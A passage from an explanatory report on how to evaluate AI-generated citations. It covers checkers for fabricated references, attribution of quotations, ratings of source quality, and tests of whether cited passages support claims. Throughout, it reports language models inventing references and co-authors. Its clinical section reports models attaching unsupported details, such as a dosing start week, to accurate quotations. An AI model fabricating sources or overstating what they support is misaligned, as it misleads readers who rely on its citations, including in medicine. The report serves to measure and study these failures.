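where PPV stands for positive predictive value. In the test sample almost a third of the references were bad, and 32 of RefChecker's 68 flags were correct. Now take 100,000 references with the arXiv rate of 0.39%. Of these, 390 are fabricated and RefChecker flags about 378 of them. It also flags about 50,500 of the 99,610 genuine ones. Only 0.74% of its flags are correct, or about 1 in 135.

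The test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. The bad references also included some with wrong authors, venues or DOIs, so the sensitivity for pure fabrications may differ. Even allowing for these limits, the tool is unsuitable for such a search. With only 71 good references in the test, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as low as 39%, but even at that rate and with perfect sensitivity, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, a checker with perfect sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.39%, the same as the rate of fabrication.

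More accurate checkers still raise mostly false alarms when few references are faulty. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested language models and other verifiers on 1,119 references, a little over half of them faulty. Claude Opus 4.7, without access to a database, caught 90.6% of the faulty references but also flagged 15.4% of the valid ones. If only 0.39% of references were faulty, about 1 in 44 of its flags would be correct. The best combination applied fixed rules first and passed only the undecided references to a language model with search tools. It caught 99.0% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the valid ones, so about 1 in 10 of its flags would be correct at the same 0.39% rate. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the rules alongside the benchmark.

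A language model used as a checker can also mistake unfamiliar works for invented ones. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 41.1% for papers from 2021–2023 and 75.9% for papers from 2024–2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate stayed at about 12 to 13%. An evaluator who used GPT-5.1 would penalise models for citing recent work.

A paper with several suspicious references is more likely to contain a hallucinated one than a paper with only one suspicious reference. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found 2,950 papers from language-processing conferences with at least one suspicious reference, and manual checks confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of them. The share was 5.5% among papers with one suspicious reference, 61% among those with four and 100% among the ten papers with nine or more. Parsing errors rarely affect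 many references in the same paper, whereas an author who trusts one invented reference has often accepted others.

### Correcting an observed rate

An evaluator who only wants to know how often a model fabricates does not need every flag to be right. If the checker's error rates are known, a formula can remove their average effect. The checker flags some of the fabricated references and some of the genuine ones, so the observed share of flags is

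$$\rho^* = \alpha\rho + (1-\beta)(1-\rho)$$

where ρ is the true share of fabricated references, α the sensitivity and β the specificity. Solving for ρ gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, set out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\rho^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}$$

Suppose that RefChecker flags 600 of 1,000 references from a model. With its sensitivity of 0.970 and specificity of 0.493, the estimate is

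$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{0.600 + 0.493 - 1}{0.970 + 0.493 - 1} = \frac{0.093}{0.463} \approx 0.20$$

The model fabricates about 20% of its references, not 60%. However, this estimate depends on the checker's error rates, and the 71 good references leave its specificity uncertain, with plausible values from about 0.38 to 0.61. At 0.61, the corrected rate is 36%. At 0.38, it is below zero, which is impossible and means that false alarms alone could explain all the flags. The formula fails when a checker flags good and bad references equally often, because the denominator is then zero, and HalRef comes close to doing this.

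The correction is hardest where fabrication is rare. If 0.39% of references were fabricated, RefChecker would flag 50.9% of all references, compared with 50.7% if none were. To detect that difference, an evaluator would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. Zhao and colleagues could measure an effect this small because they estimated their false-alarm rate from millions of references that predate language models. Subtracting that baseline gives essentially the numerator of this formula.

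### Are Naser's rates too high?

Naser counted every reference scoring below 80 points as hallucinated, including the "probable" matches, and published rates from 11.4% to 56.8% depending on the model. To validate the scores, Naser took 75 references from each group and had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for them. It classified as real all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65 points.

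The paper describes its rates as "conservative estimates of true hallucination". A conservative estimate of a fault should err on the low side, but counting genuine references as hallucinated pushes the rate up. The size of the error can be worked out from Naser's own figures:

| Group | References | Share real in the sample | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (80 or more) | 40,529 | 75 of 75 | 40,529 |
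| Probable (65–79) | 16,939 | 71 of 75 | 16,036 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 of 75 | 1,289 |
| Total | 69,557 | | 57,854 |

The published rule classifies 41.7% of all references as hallucinated. The sample suggests that about 16.8% were, or between 14 and 20% given the small number checked. By that estimate, the published rate is about two and a half times too high. Naser's own typology also suggests that the rate is too high, since it labels 58.3% of the "hallucinated" references "probable real".

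The lower cut-off also changes how the models rank. With a cut-off of 65 points, the rates run from 9.3% for GPT-5-mini to 23.8% for Kimi K2.5, which replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 (22.8%) as the worst. Llama 4 Maverick's rate falls from 33.5% to 11.8%, moving it from fourth place to second, while GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth.

The correction relies on another model's web searches, and the sample is too small to correct each model separately. One could also defend the stricter cut-off by arguing that readers need an accurate title, not just a traceable one. The 41.7% would then be a rate of inaccurate references, many of them to works that exist.

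### Found, not found, cannot tell

These errors are easier to avoid if the checker can return three verdicts. "Found" means a record matches the reference closely enough to identify the work. "Not found" requires either a complete search without a match or a record that contradicts the reference. "Cannot tell" covers failed lookups, unreadable entries and types of source that the databases index poorly.

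İlter's corrected audit separates references that it could not check from those that it searched for and did not find. This matters because a database may refuse or limit automated queries, and a program that treats an error message as "no record" will flag genuine works. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) went further in *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing education papers. They searched by hand for the 239 titles that Semantic Scholar did not match, and counted a reference as hallucinated only if it also contained demonstrably false details.

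How many databases must fail to find a work is another choice. Kim and colleagues compared several rules on the same searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv:

| Rule for flagging a reference | Faulty references caught | Valid references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half confirm it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

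Flagging a reference only when all three lookups fail removes most false alarms but misses three quarters of the faulty references, many of which use a real title. The study's own rule-based program, which also looks for contradictions in the other fields, caught 82.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the valid ones. A work missing from only one database should be labelled "cannot tell".

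The evaluator then has to choose how to count that group. The rule-based program could not decide 14% of the references. When Kim and colleagues excluded these, the program caught 99.2% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the valid ones. Counting the undecided references as valid lowered the first figure to 82.0%, and counting them as hallucinated raised the second to 14.0%. A checker that left every difficult case undecided could look nearly perfect, so evaluators should always report the share of references it decided along with its score.

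It is safest to report a model's fabrication rate as a range that allows for the undecided references. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 references are found, 70 are not found and 80 remain undecided. If the found references are genuine and the 70 not found are fabricated, the rate is between 7%, with all the undecided references genuine, and 15%, with all of them fabricated. Leaving out the undecided references would give 7.6%, which is accurate only if they are fabricated as often as the rest. That is unlikely, since obscure and very recent works are both harder to find and easier to get wrong.

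A manual search can narrow the range. If someone checks a random 40 of the 80 and finds 10 fabrications, the best estimate for all 80 is 20, and the overall rate becomes 9%. Agreement between models can help decide which of the other 40 to check first. In Naser's data, only 16.5% of the titles that a single model produced had a confirmed match, compared with 87.4% of those from two models and 95.6% of those from three or more. Agreement should not settle whether a work exists, because models agree most often on well-known works.

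## Checking who is credited and how trustworthy the source is

A citation to a real quotation or paper can still credit the wrong person or rely on a source that deserves little trust. People use "credibility" for both, but a citation can have one problem without the other. If a model answers a health question with a claim from a Facebook post, names the person who wrote it and links to it, the credit is correct but the post is a weak source for medical advice. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, one model gave the exact title of a published study of fat tissue and the heart, but added the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. The study may be an excellent source, but the number leads the reader to someone else's work.

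### How QUILL checks the source

Xiao and colleagues' authenticity check looks up the author and work that a quotation comes from, and their source-match score uses the result. The evaluator extracts the author or work named in the surrounding text and compares it with the source found by the check, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the text credits Confucius and the model supplies a genuine line by another Chinese philosopher, the quotation scores 1 for authenticity and 0 for source match.

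The eleven tested models averaged between 0.08 and 0.39, far below their authenticity scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, although the paper's text lists GPT-4o, which scored 0.23, as the top model. All eleven models are now outdated, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

They are hard to interpret even for the old models, because some contexts name no source. One of the sample prompts is a passage about China's role in the world, with no author or work on either side of the gap. Xiao and colleagues apply the criterion to the source in the context "if any", but do not explain how they score a context without one. The choice can change the average a great deal. Suppose that 300 of the 600 contexts name a source and that a model matches 120 of them:

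| Treatment of the 300 contexts without a source | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 120 / 300 | 0.40 |
| Score them 0 | 120 / 600 | 0.20 |
| Score them 1 | 420 / 600 | 0.70 |

The published scores slightly limit how many contexts could have lacked a source. If those contexts scored 1, no model could score below their share of the total, so the lowest score of 0.08 means that at most 8% of contexts lacked a source. If they scored 0, DeepSeek-R1's 0.39 means that at least 39% of contexts named one. In that case, 0.39 would be a perfect result if exactly 39% named a source, but a poor one if far more did.

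QUILL's own system scored 1.00, which would be impossible if contexts that name no source scored zero, unless every context named one. However, QUILL presents this score as a result of taking the quotations from a database, which ensures that they are real but not that the person named in the context said them.

Xiao and colleagues report almost no correlation (−0.04) between authenticity and source match, which is also puzzling. A fabricated quotation has no true source, so it should always fail the source match, and the two scores should tend to rise together. If Xiao and colleagues calculated the correlation quotation by quotation, some fabrications may have passed the source match, perhaps because the search results repeated the name in the context.

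QUILL also leaves out a step that most evaluations need, which is working out whom the answer credits. Its prompts tell the model to output only the quotation, so the context supplies the credit. In ordinary use, a model writes both the quotation and the name. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested how well 13 models work out who is credited in news articles. Trained students had marked 645 statements in 43 articles and noted the source of each. The models found 62 to 84% of these statements and gave the right name for 80 to 90%.

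The second range must cover only the statements that a model found, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 62% of the statements but got 88% of the names right. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found the most statements, got both the statement and the name right about 67% of the time. The models handled quotation marks and phrases such as "according to" well, but more often missed indirect speech and unnamed groups, as in "several of them said". Direct quotations in a chatbot's answer should therefore be easier than these figures suggest, and an evaluator can avoid most of the problem by asking the model to give the author in a separate field.

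### References, field by field

A scholarly reference has separate fields, so an evaluator can score each one. In the biomedical study, researchers took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and either PubMed number or DOI. The models had no web search and gave 24,518 usable responses.

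The researchers searched for the title in four indexes, then checked whether an identifier led to the same paper. If it did, they compared the journal, year and authors with the paper's record. The listed authors had to match the start of the true list, in order, by surname and first initial. A correct first author followed by invented co-authors counted as an error.

Across all 26 models, 14.9% of the responses were correct in every field. The five models released in 2026 did better, at 31.8%, but they fabricated references slightly more often than they got every field right. The table gives the full breakdown for those five, with the three middle rows calculated from the study's results for each model.

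| Outcome, models released in 2026 | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Correct in every field | 31.8% |
| Real paper and working identifier, but another field wrong | 17.5% |
| Real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 9.3% |
| Model declined to answer | 6.1% |
| No matching paper found | 35.3% |

About a third of the responses were neither fabricated nor fully correct. Nearly all the refusals came from Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1% of its prompts. Counting refusals as responses can make a fabrication rate look low. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 10.2% of all its responses but 21.3% of those in which it gave a reference. The pooled figures also depend on which models are included. Mistral Small supplied about a quarter of the responses from the 2026 models and half of the fabrications.

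Most of the field errors are in the author list. Among all 26 models' references that had a working identifier, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. When the authors were wrong, the model had usually kept the real first author and invented the others.

Some of these errors make a paper harder to find than others. An invented co-author misstates who did the work, but the title and identifier still lead to the paper. A wrong year or journal rarely prevents a reader from finding it if the title is right. A wrong identifier is more serious because it leads to an unrelated paper, and the reader may conclude that the reference is invented, although a title search would still find the right paper. A wrong title does the most harm when the identifier fails too. If the identifier works, the reader can still find the paper, but the study would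 class the reference as fabricated because it searches for the title first.

An evaluator can therefore report several rates from the same responses. Of the references from the 2026 models, 31.8% were fully correct, 49.3% had an identifier that led to the named paper, and 58.6% had the title of a real paper. An editor preparing a bibliography needs the strictest rate, but the most lenient is enough for a reader who only wants to check a claim.

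Under the rule for authors, a model that writes one name and "et al." gets full credit, while a model that lists ten authors and gets the last one wrong gets none. A model can therefore score higher just by listing fewer authors. Asking every model for the same number of authors would make the comparison fairer.

Small differences between models are also weak evidence, because there were only 69 passages. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct in every field in 54.6% of its responses (95% confidence interval 41.8 to 66.9%) and GPT-5.5 in 48.1% (39.4 to 57.2%), so the data cannot show which is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is clearly behind both at 19.9%.

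The score measures only whether the model accurately described the paper it chose, so a fully correct reference may still be the wrong one for the passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself fabricated, so there was no original paper to recover.

### Scoring the quality of a page

Accurate details do not make a source trustworthy. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of the web pages that AI systems cite. They put 100 queries to eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google, and collected 3,996 cited pages. There were 20 queries each on shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking, debates and everyday questions from a forum. A judge model, Qwen-Plus, graded every page from 1 to 5 on eight metrics.

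| Metric | Weight | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | 1.5 | A complete and direct answer to the query |
| Factual accuracy | 1.5 | Claims with citations to primary sources |
| Objectivity | 1.5 | A neutral tone and several viewpoints |
| Freshness | 1 | An update within about the past year |
| Author accountability | 1 | A named author with verifiable credentials |
| Ownership accountability | 1 | Open details of address, leadership and funding |
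| Domain authority | 1 | A government, university, major news or long-established site |
| Layout clarity | 1 | No intrusive advertising |

If *C* stands for the three content grades and *M* for the other five, the overall score is

$$Q = 100 \times \frac{1.5\,(C_1+C_2+C_3) + M_1+M_2+M_3+M_4+M_5}{47.5}$$

where 47.5 is the highest possible total.

GPT-5 came first with 89.1 and led on six of the eight metrics. Grok-4.1-Fast followed with 83.4, then the search tool Gensee with 81.8. Google's ordinary search came seventh with 79.9, and the search tool Tavily came last with 78.3. GPT-5's pages were slightly less relevant to the queries than Google's (3.92 against 3.95), but it scored higher on metrics such as accuracy, objectivity and authority. One of the researchers works at GenseeAI, which makes Gensee. The companies have since released newer models.

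The weights are less strict about content than they look. Each content metric counts for more than any of the other five metrics, but those five together make up 53% of the total. A page that gets 1 for factual accuracy and 5 for everything else would score 87.4, higher than the average for every system except GPT-5. The rubric gives a 1 only for claims that are false, dangerous or already debunked, and a recent date and a clean layout should not make up for that.

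Prestige also enters the score several times. The metrics for author, owner and domain carry almost a third of the weight, and their scores tend to be correlated. Under the instructions, the judge gives any .gov or .edu site a 5 for domain authority, whatever the page contains. Even the factual accuracy score depends partly on reputation, because citations to government, university and scientific sources earn the top grade. A page with true but unreferenced statements gets a 3, and the judge has no instruction to look up the facts.

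Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand to calibrate the judge. Jin and colleagues write that the judge stayed within 0.5 points of the students on every metric, but their table shows larger average errors for ownership (0.54), relevance (0.56) and freshness (0.91). They took the judge's worked examples from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages could be larger.

Random errors in the judge's grades would largely cancel out, because the systems supplied more than 300 pages each on average, but a consistent error would not. If the judge graded Tavily's pages half a point too low for relevance, correcting this would add 1.6 points to Tavily's total and lift it from twelfth place to eighth. An error of that size would not eliminate GPT-5's lead, but it could change the order in the lower half of the table.

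### Looking up the whole website

Grading every page takes a lot of work, so many evaluators look up the website in a list of rated domains instead. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) for the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and obtained 7,583 summaries containing 61,212 links. They took their ratings from PC1, which combines several expert and public ratings of news sites into one score from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

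The domains cited in Google's summaries averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results. That comparison weights every link equally, although readers are more likely to notice the one at the top. The top result for each search scored higher than the summaries' sources (0.777 to 0.740), as did the top three results (0.753 to 0.736). Whether the summaries cite better sources than the search results therefore depends on how far down the page a person reads.

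Social media probably accounts for much of the gap. Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms supplied 49.9% of the links on the first page but only 14.2% of those in the summaries.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also tried three other sets of ratings, each time using only the domains that PC1 also covers. The gap remained large with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for accuracy and political leaning. It shrank to 0.013 with the second set and reversed slightly, to −0.007, with the third, although the reversal could be due to chance. When measured with PC1 on those last two groups of domains, the gap was only 0.008 and 0.005. The choice of domains therefore changed the result more than any disagreement between the ratings did.

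### The websites that nobody has rated

PC1 covers 60.4% of the links in the summaries and 48.6% of those on the first page. The averages exclude the rest, including links to nfl.com, the American football league's own site, which is an obvious source for its schedule.

A short calculation shows what the missing ratings could do. If *c* is the share of links with a rating, *r* their average and *u* the average that the others would get, the average for all the links is

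$$\bar{r} = c\,r + (1-c)\,u$$

If the unrated links had an average rating of 0.5 in both groups, the overall averages would be 0.64 for the summaries and 0.55 for the first page, so the gap would shrink from 0.12 to 0.09. If they averaged 0.4 in the summaries and 0.7 on the first page, the first page would score higher overall, at 0.66 compared with 0.60. The published averages do not rule out either case, so an evaluator should always report the share of links with a rating.

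An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings and concluded that Google's summaries cite less credible sources than its ordinary results. Those ratings covered only 18.7% of the references in the summaries and 20.8% of the ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found the opposite with ratings from the same website, so the choice of ratings cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two teams also used different queries and collected their data at different times.

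*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes an audit that counts all government websites as credible and leaves out domains without a rating "to avoid biasing results". Leaving them out avoids bias only if they are about as reliable as the rated ones. Small local sites and specialist organisations are likely to lack a rating, but they may differ greatly in quality.

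Large platforms cause a similar problem. According to *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025), the rating company NewsGuard gives no score to platforms such as Facebook. A link to Facebook would be left out of an average based on NewsGuard but would lower one based on PC1. Even a rated domain may lack a number. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), 51% of the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings gave only a category, so an evaluator who wants an average has to assign numbers to categories such as "high" and "mixed".

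### Good websites, poor pages and contested outlets

A domain rating assumes that the pages on a website are about equally reliable. PC1 has separate ratings for Facebook's news section (0.833) and the rest of the site (0.407), but most domains have only one. A newspaper's investigations and its opinion columns therefore share a rating, as do a hospital's YouTube channel and an anonymous one. PubMed, which the US government runs, lists retracted papers alongside sound ones, and both would get a 5 for domain authority under SourceBench's rule for .gov sites.

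Page scores and domain scores can also favour different systems. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compares the pages behind Google's AI summaries with ordinary search results for 3,103 medical questions. It uses two checklists for health websites, with criteria such as authorship, disclosure and how current the page is. The ordinary results scored higher on four of the six measures, and there was no difference on the other two. On health searches in the PC1 study, however, the summaries scored higher, at 0.737 to 0.645.

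The two results are compatible, since the questions differed and a reputable site can publish a page without an author or a date. The differences between the pages were also small. The largest was about a fifth of a standard deviation, for the authority of the author or publisher. Neither method checks whether the medical content is correct.

A single rating can also conceal disagreement about an outlet. Suppose that four raters all give one newspaper 0.5, while two give another newspaper 0.9 and two give it 0.1. Both newspapers average 0.5, even though the raters disagree sharply about the second. This may be uncommon, because Hause Lin and colleagues, who introduced PC1 in 2023, found close agreement among sets of ratings for news sites. But raters can generally agree across thousands of domains and still disagree about a few prominent outlets, which will dominate a model's score if it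 cites them often. An evaluator can report the spread of the ratings, or recalculate the average with each rater left out in turn.

### Signals of authority on health pages

Another approach is to record the features that readers use to judge a page. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and examined the 615 sources it cited. Their framework has four parts:

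- author credentials, meaning whether the page names an author and gives qualifications
- institutional affiliation, meaning what kind of organisation published it
- quality assurance, meaning whether it lists references, states that a medical professional reviewed it and has a recent date
- digital authority, meaning technical features such as its standing in search engines

The sources look strong when judged by type of publisher. Established institutions supplied 75.7% of them, or 65.0% without Wikipedia. The Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic each supplied about 10%. But 64.7% of the pages named no author, 60.8% listed no references, and only 29.6% mentioned a medical review.

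The signals often conflict. Commercial health sites mentioned a medical review on 71.1% of their pages, compared with 13.4% for government sites and 11.4% for journals, so judging by this signal alone would make commercial sites look more reliable than peer-reviewed journals. Journals have their own review system and do not need to mention it on each page, whereas a company without an established reputation has a reason to mention a review. Companies can also add a review statement or a new date to attract citations from AI systems without improving the content.

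Some of the coding looks incomplete. Jacques and colleagues used a program based on the language model Claude to record most of the signals, and it found references in only 80% of the journal sources. Nearly all journal articles have references, so the program may have missed some, perhaps because it read a summary page instead of the article. The framework usefully describes what ChatGPT cites, but it does not test whether the cited pages are accurate. To find out whether the signals predict accuracy, researchers could ask doctors to check a sample of pages and then see which signals the accurate ones share.

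### Reporting source quality separately

An evaluation should score whether the cited page supports the claim separately from the quality of the source. A page from a leading hospital may not mention the claim, and an unreliable blog may state a false claim word for word. If one system scores 0.9 for source quality and 0.6 for support, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9, both average 0.75. But the first system's developers should improve how it uses its sources, while the second's should improve its search.

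The study of Google's summaries calls source quality and support "largely independent", which would strengthen this argument, but it does not report how strongly the two are correlated. Its figures by topic suggest that they may be related. The five topics with the highest share of supported claims, among them health, politics and science, all had source ratings above the overall average of 0.732. Shopping, technology, and jobs and education had less support and ratings between 0.62 and 0.69. Topics differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that better sources lead to better support. Even if the correlation were strong, an evaluator could not use it to tell whether source quality or support had failed in a particular citation.

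Good sources do not guarantee a correct answer either. In SourceBench, GPT-4o ranked fourth for the quality of its sources but last among nine systems on multi-step research questions. It answered 5.0% of them correctly, compared with 18.3% for GPT-5. This comparison is rough because it used only 20 questions and accepted only exact answers.

How trustworthy a source is also depends on the claim it is cited for. A Facebook post is poor evidence that a drug works, but it is the best evidence of what its author wrote. For the wording of Mandela's 2003 speech, his foundation's transcript is better than a newspaper report, however highly the newspaper is rated. A fixed rating for each website doesn't account for this, so an evaluator should also check whether the person or organization behind the source was in a position to know the claim.

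## Testing whether the cited passage supports the claim

To check whether a source supports the claim a model cites it for, an evaluator has to compare the claim with the cited passage. Current methods derive from a test performed by human judges, which other researchers later automated with an entailment model.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a typical reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

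A statement has to make sense on its own before a judge can test whether the cited passage supports it. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "He was 25 years old". The judge first has to restate this as a claim about Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* appeared. The cited Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968), but not his age. The claim still passes, because a reader can work out the age. A less clear case is a passage with the running times of three films, which supports a claim about the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these are its three parts.

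A statement can pass the test and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

### ALCE's recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test in ALCE, presented in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. A system answers a question using 100-word passages and may cite up to three per sentence. An entailment model then returns 1 if the passages it receives support the sentence and 0 if not.

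Write $C_i$ for the passages cited for sentence $s_i$, and $\phi(P, s)$ for the entailment model's verdict on passages *P* and sentence *s*. Citation recall is scored for each sentence:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \text{ if } C_i \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Precision is scored for each citation, and it depends on whether the citation is irrelevant. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations can do so without it:

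$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

The citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The final scores are the average recall over all sentences and the average citation score over all citations.

Take an answer with three sentences and five citations:

1. "Mandela spoke at a Boston high school in June 1990", citing passages A and B.
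2. "At the launch of an education channel in 2003, he called education a powerful weapon", citing C and D.
3. "Spending on schools raises national income", citing E.

| Passage | Content | Enough alone? | Others enough without it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | His speech at a Boston high school on his first American tour, undated | No | No | 1 |
| B | The date of that tour, June 1990 | No | No | 1 |
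| C | A dated transcript of the speech at the launch | Yes | No | 1 |
| D | A news report of the 2003 launch that does not quote him | No | Yes | 0 |
| E | The transcript again | No | No | 0 |

The first two sentences have full support and the third has none, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Passage E doesn't count because the sentence that cites it lacks full support.

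The verdict on passage D is harsh, since the report confirms the launch and its date. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalises citations that support part of a sentence. Their human annotators gave credit for partial support, which would raise the precision here to 80%. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes the same problem in an answer where one passage supported a whole sentence and another supported only one of its facts. ALCE counted the second passage as redundant, although a writer could reasonably have cited it.

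ALCE's automatic verdicts matched those of Gao and colleagues' annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant.

A system can also get a high support score without giving a good answer. On one of ALCE's three sets of questions, copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it scored 98.7% for both recall and precision. This method gave fewer than half as many of the correct answers as ChatGPT did, so correctness needs to be measured as well as support. Selecting answers by their support score also inflates that score. In a sample that people also rated, generating four answers and keeping the one with the best automatic recall raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6.

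### Splitting, coverage and partial support

ALCE splits answers into sentences, and one unsupported detail fails the whole sentence, so long sentences are harder to pass. If every sentence contains four facts and each fact independently has a 90% chance of being supported, only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the sentences will be fully supported, while scoring each fact separately will give 90%. Scoring facts separately also shows which detail lacks support, but it requires another model to split the sentences into facts that make sense on their own.

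Some sentences, such as a friendly closing line, need no citation. ALCE counts every sentence, so these lower recall. In Zhang and colleagues' clinical study of 14 models, a language model first removes sentences that make no checkable medical claim.

The evaluator must then decide which of the preceding claims a citation counts for. Zhang and colleagues count it only for the nearest one. Under this rule, 49.6% of gpt-4.1-mini's claims are covered, because the model tends to put its citations at the end of an answer. If a citation could count for up to five preceding claims, stopping at the previous citation, the figure would be 86.3%. The same change adds only 0.3 percentage points for claude-opus-5, which cites as it goes. The stricter rule is fairer to readers, who would otherwise have to search several quotations for the one that supports a given claim.

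The treatment of partial support has a much larger effect. This table applies three rules to the same verdicts, using only claims that had at least one verified quotation:

| Credit for partial support | claude-opus-5 | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 76.9% |
| Half | 68.8% | 88.4% |
| Full | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The gap between the models is 39 points under the first rule and almost disappears under the last. Giving full credit for partial support is too generous in medicine, where the unsupported detail may be a dose. But giving no credit scores a claim with one unsupported detail the same as a claim with no evidence, so it is most informative to report the strict and lenient rates together.

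### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

The clinical study uses guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. Zhang and colleagues selected 74 subsections and had gpt-4o-mini write three questions about each: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. This produced 222 questions answerable from the guidelines.

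Another model, deepseek-v4-flash, chose the relevant sections for each question once, and all 14 models received the same sections. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and include a short quotation for each clinical claim.

Each claim then had to pass three filters: it needed a citation, its quotations had to match the cited section verbatim, and the quotations had to support every point of the claim. deepseek-v4-flash judged support from only the question, the claim and its quotations. The certified claim rate is the share of all claims that pass all three filters. For claude-opus-5, it was 37.1% (244 of 658 claims).

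The table shows results for eight of the models after each filter. Each figure is a percentage of all the model's claims. The last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verified quotation | Fully supported | With recovered evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
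| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| kimi-k3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Gpt-4.1-mini and claude-haiku-4.5 have the two lowest scores because they often omit citations or misquote the guidelines. Claude-opus-5 and kimi-k3 quote accurately, but they lose points because their quotations often support only part of the claim.

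Two of the study's authors checked the judge by labelling 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the claims and the other on 88.6%, and they agreed with each other on 91.4%. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partially supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other five, so the judge seems slightly too strict. If it made this error equally often for every model, the certified rate of claude-opus-5 would rise to about 45 to 47%, and that of gpt-5.4 to about 79%. Thirty claims are too few for a precise correction, but an error of this size would not close the gap.

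Using a different judge changes the models' scores more than it changes how the models compare. With grok-4.3 as judge, the share of claims with a verified quotation that are fully supported falls from 37.8% to 29.6% for claude-opus-5, from 76.9% to 64.1% for gpt-5.4, and by 20 points for gemini-3.8-flash. Scores also varied across three runs of the whole experiment. Claude-opus-5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and gpt-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%. The published main results are the lowest of the three for both models.

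### Quotations that stop short of the claim

Most of the failures are unsupported additions, in which the quotation supports part of a claim but the model has added a further detail. In one answer, claude-opus-5 recommends 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Such additions account for 347 of this model's 401 claims that failed the final filter. Another 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation, for instance by changing "should" to "must".

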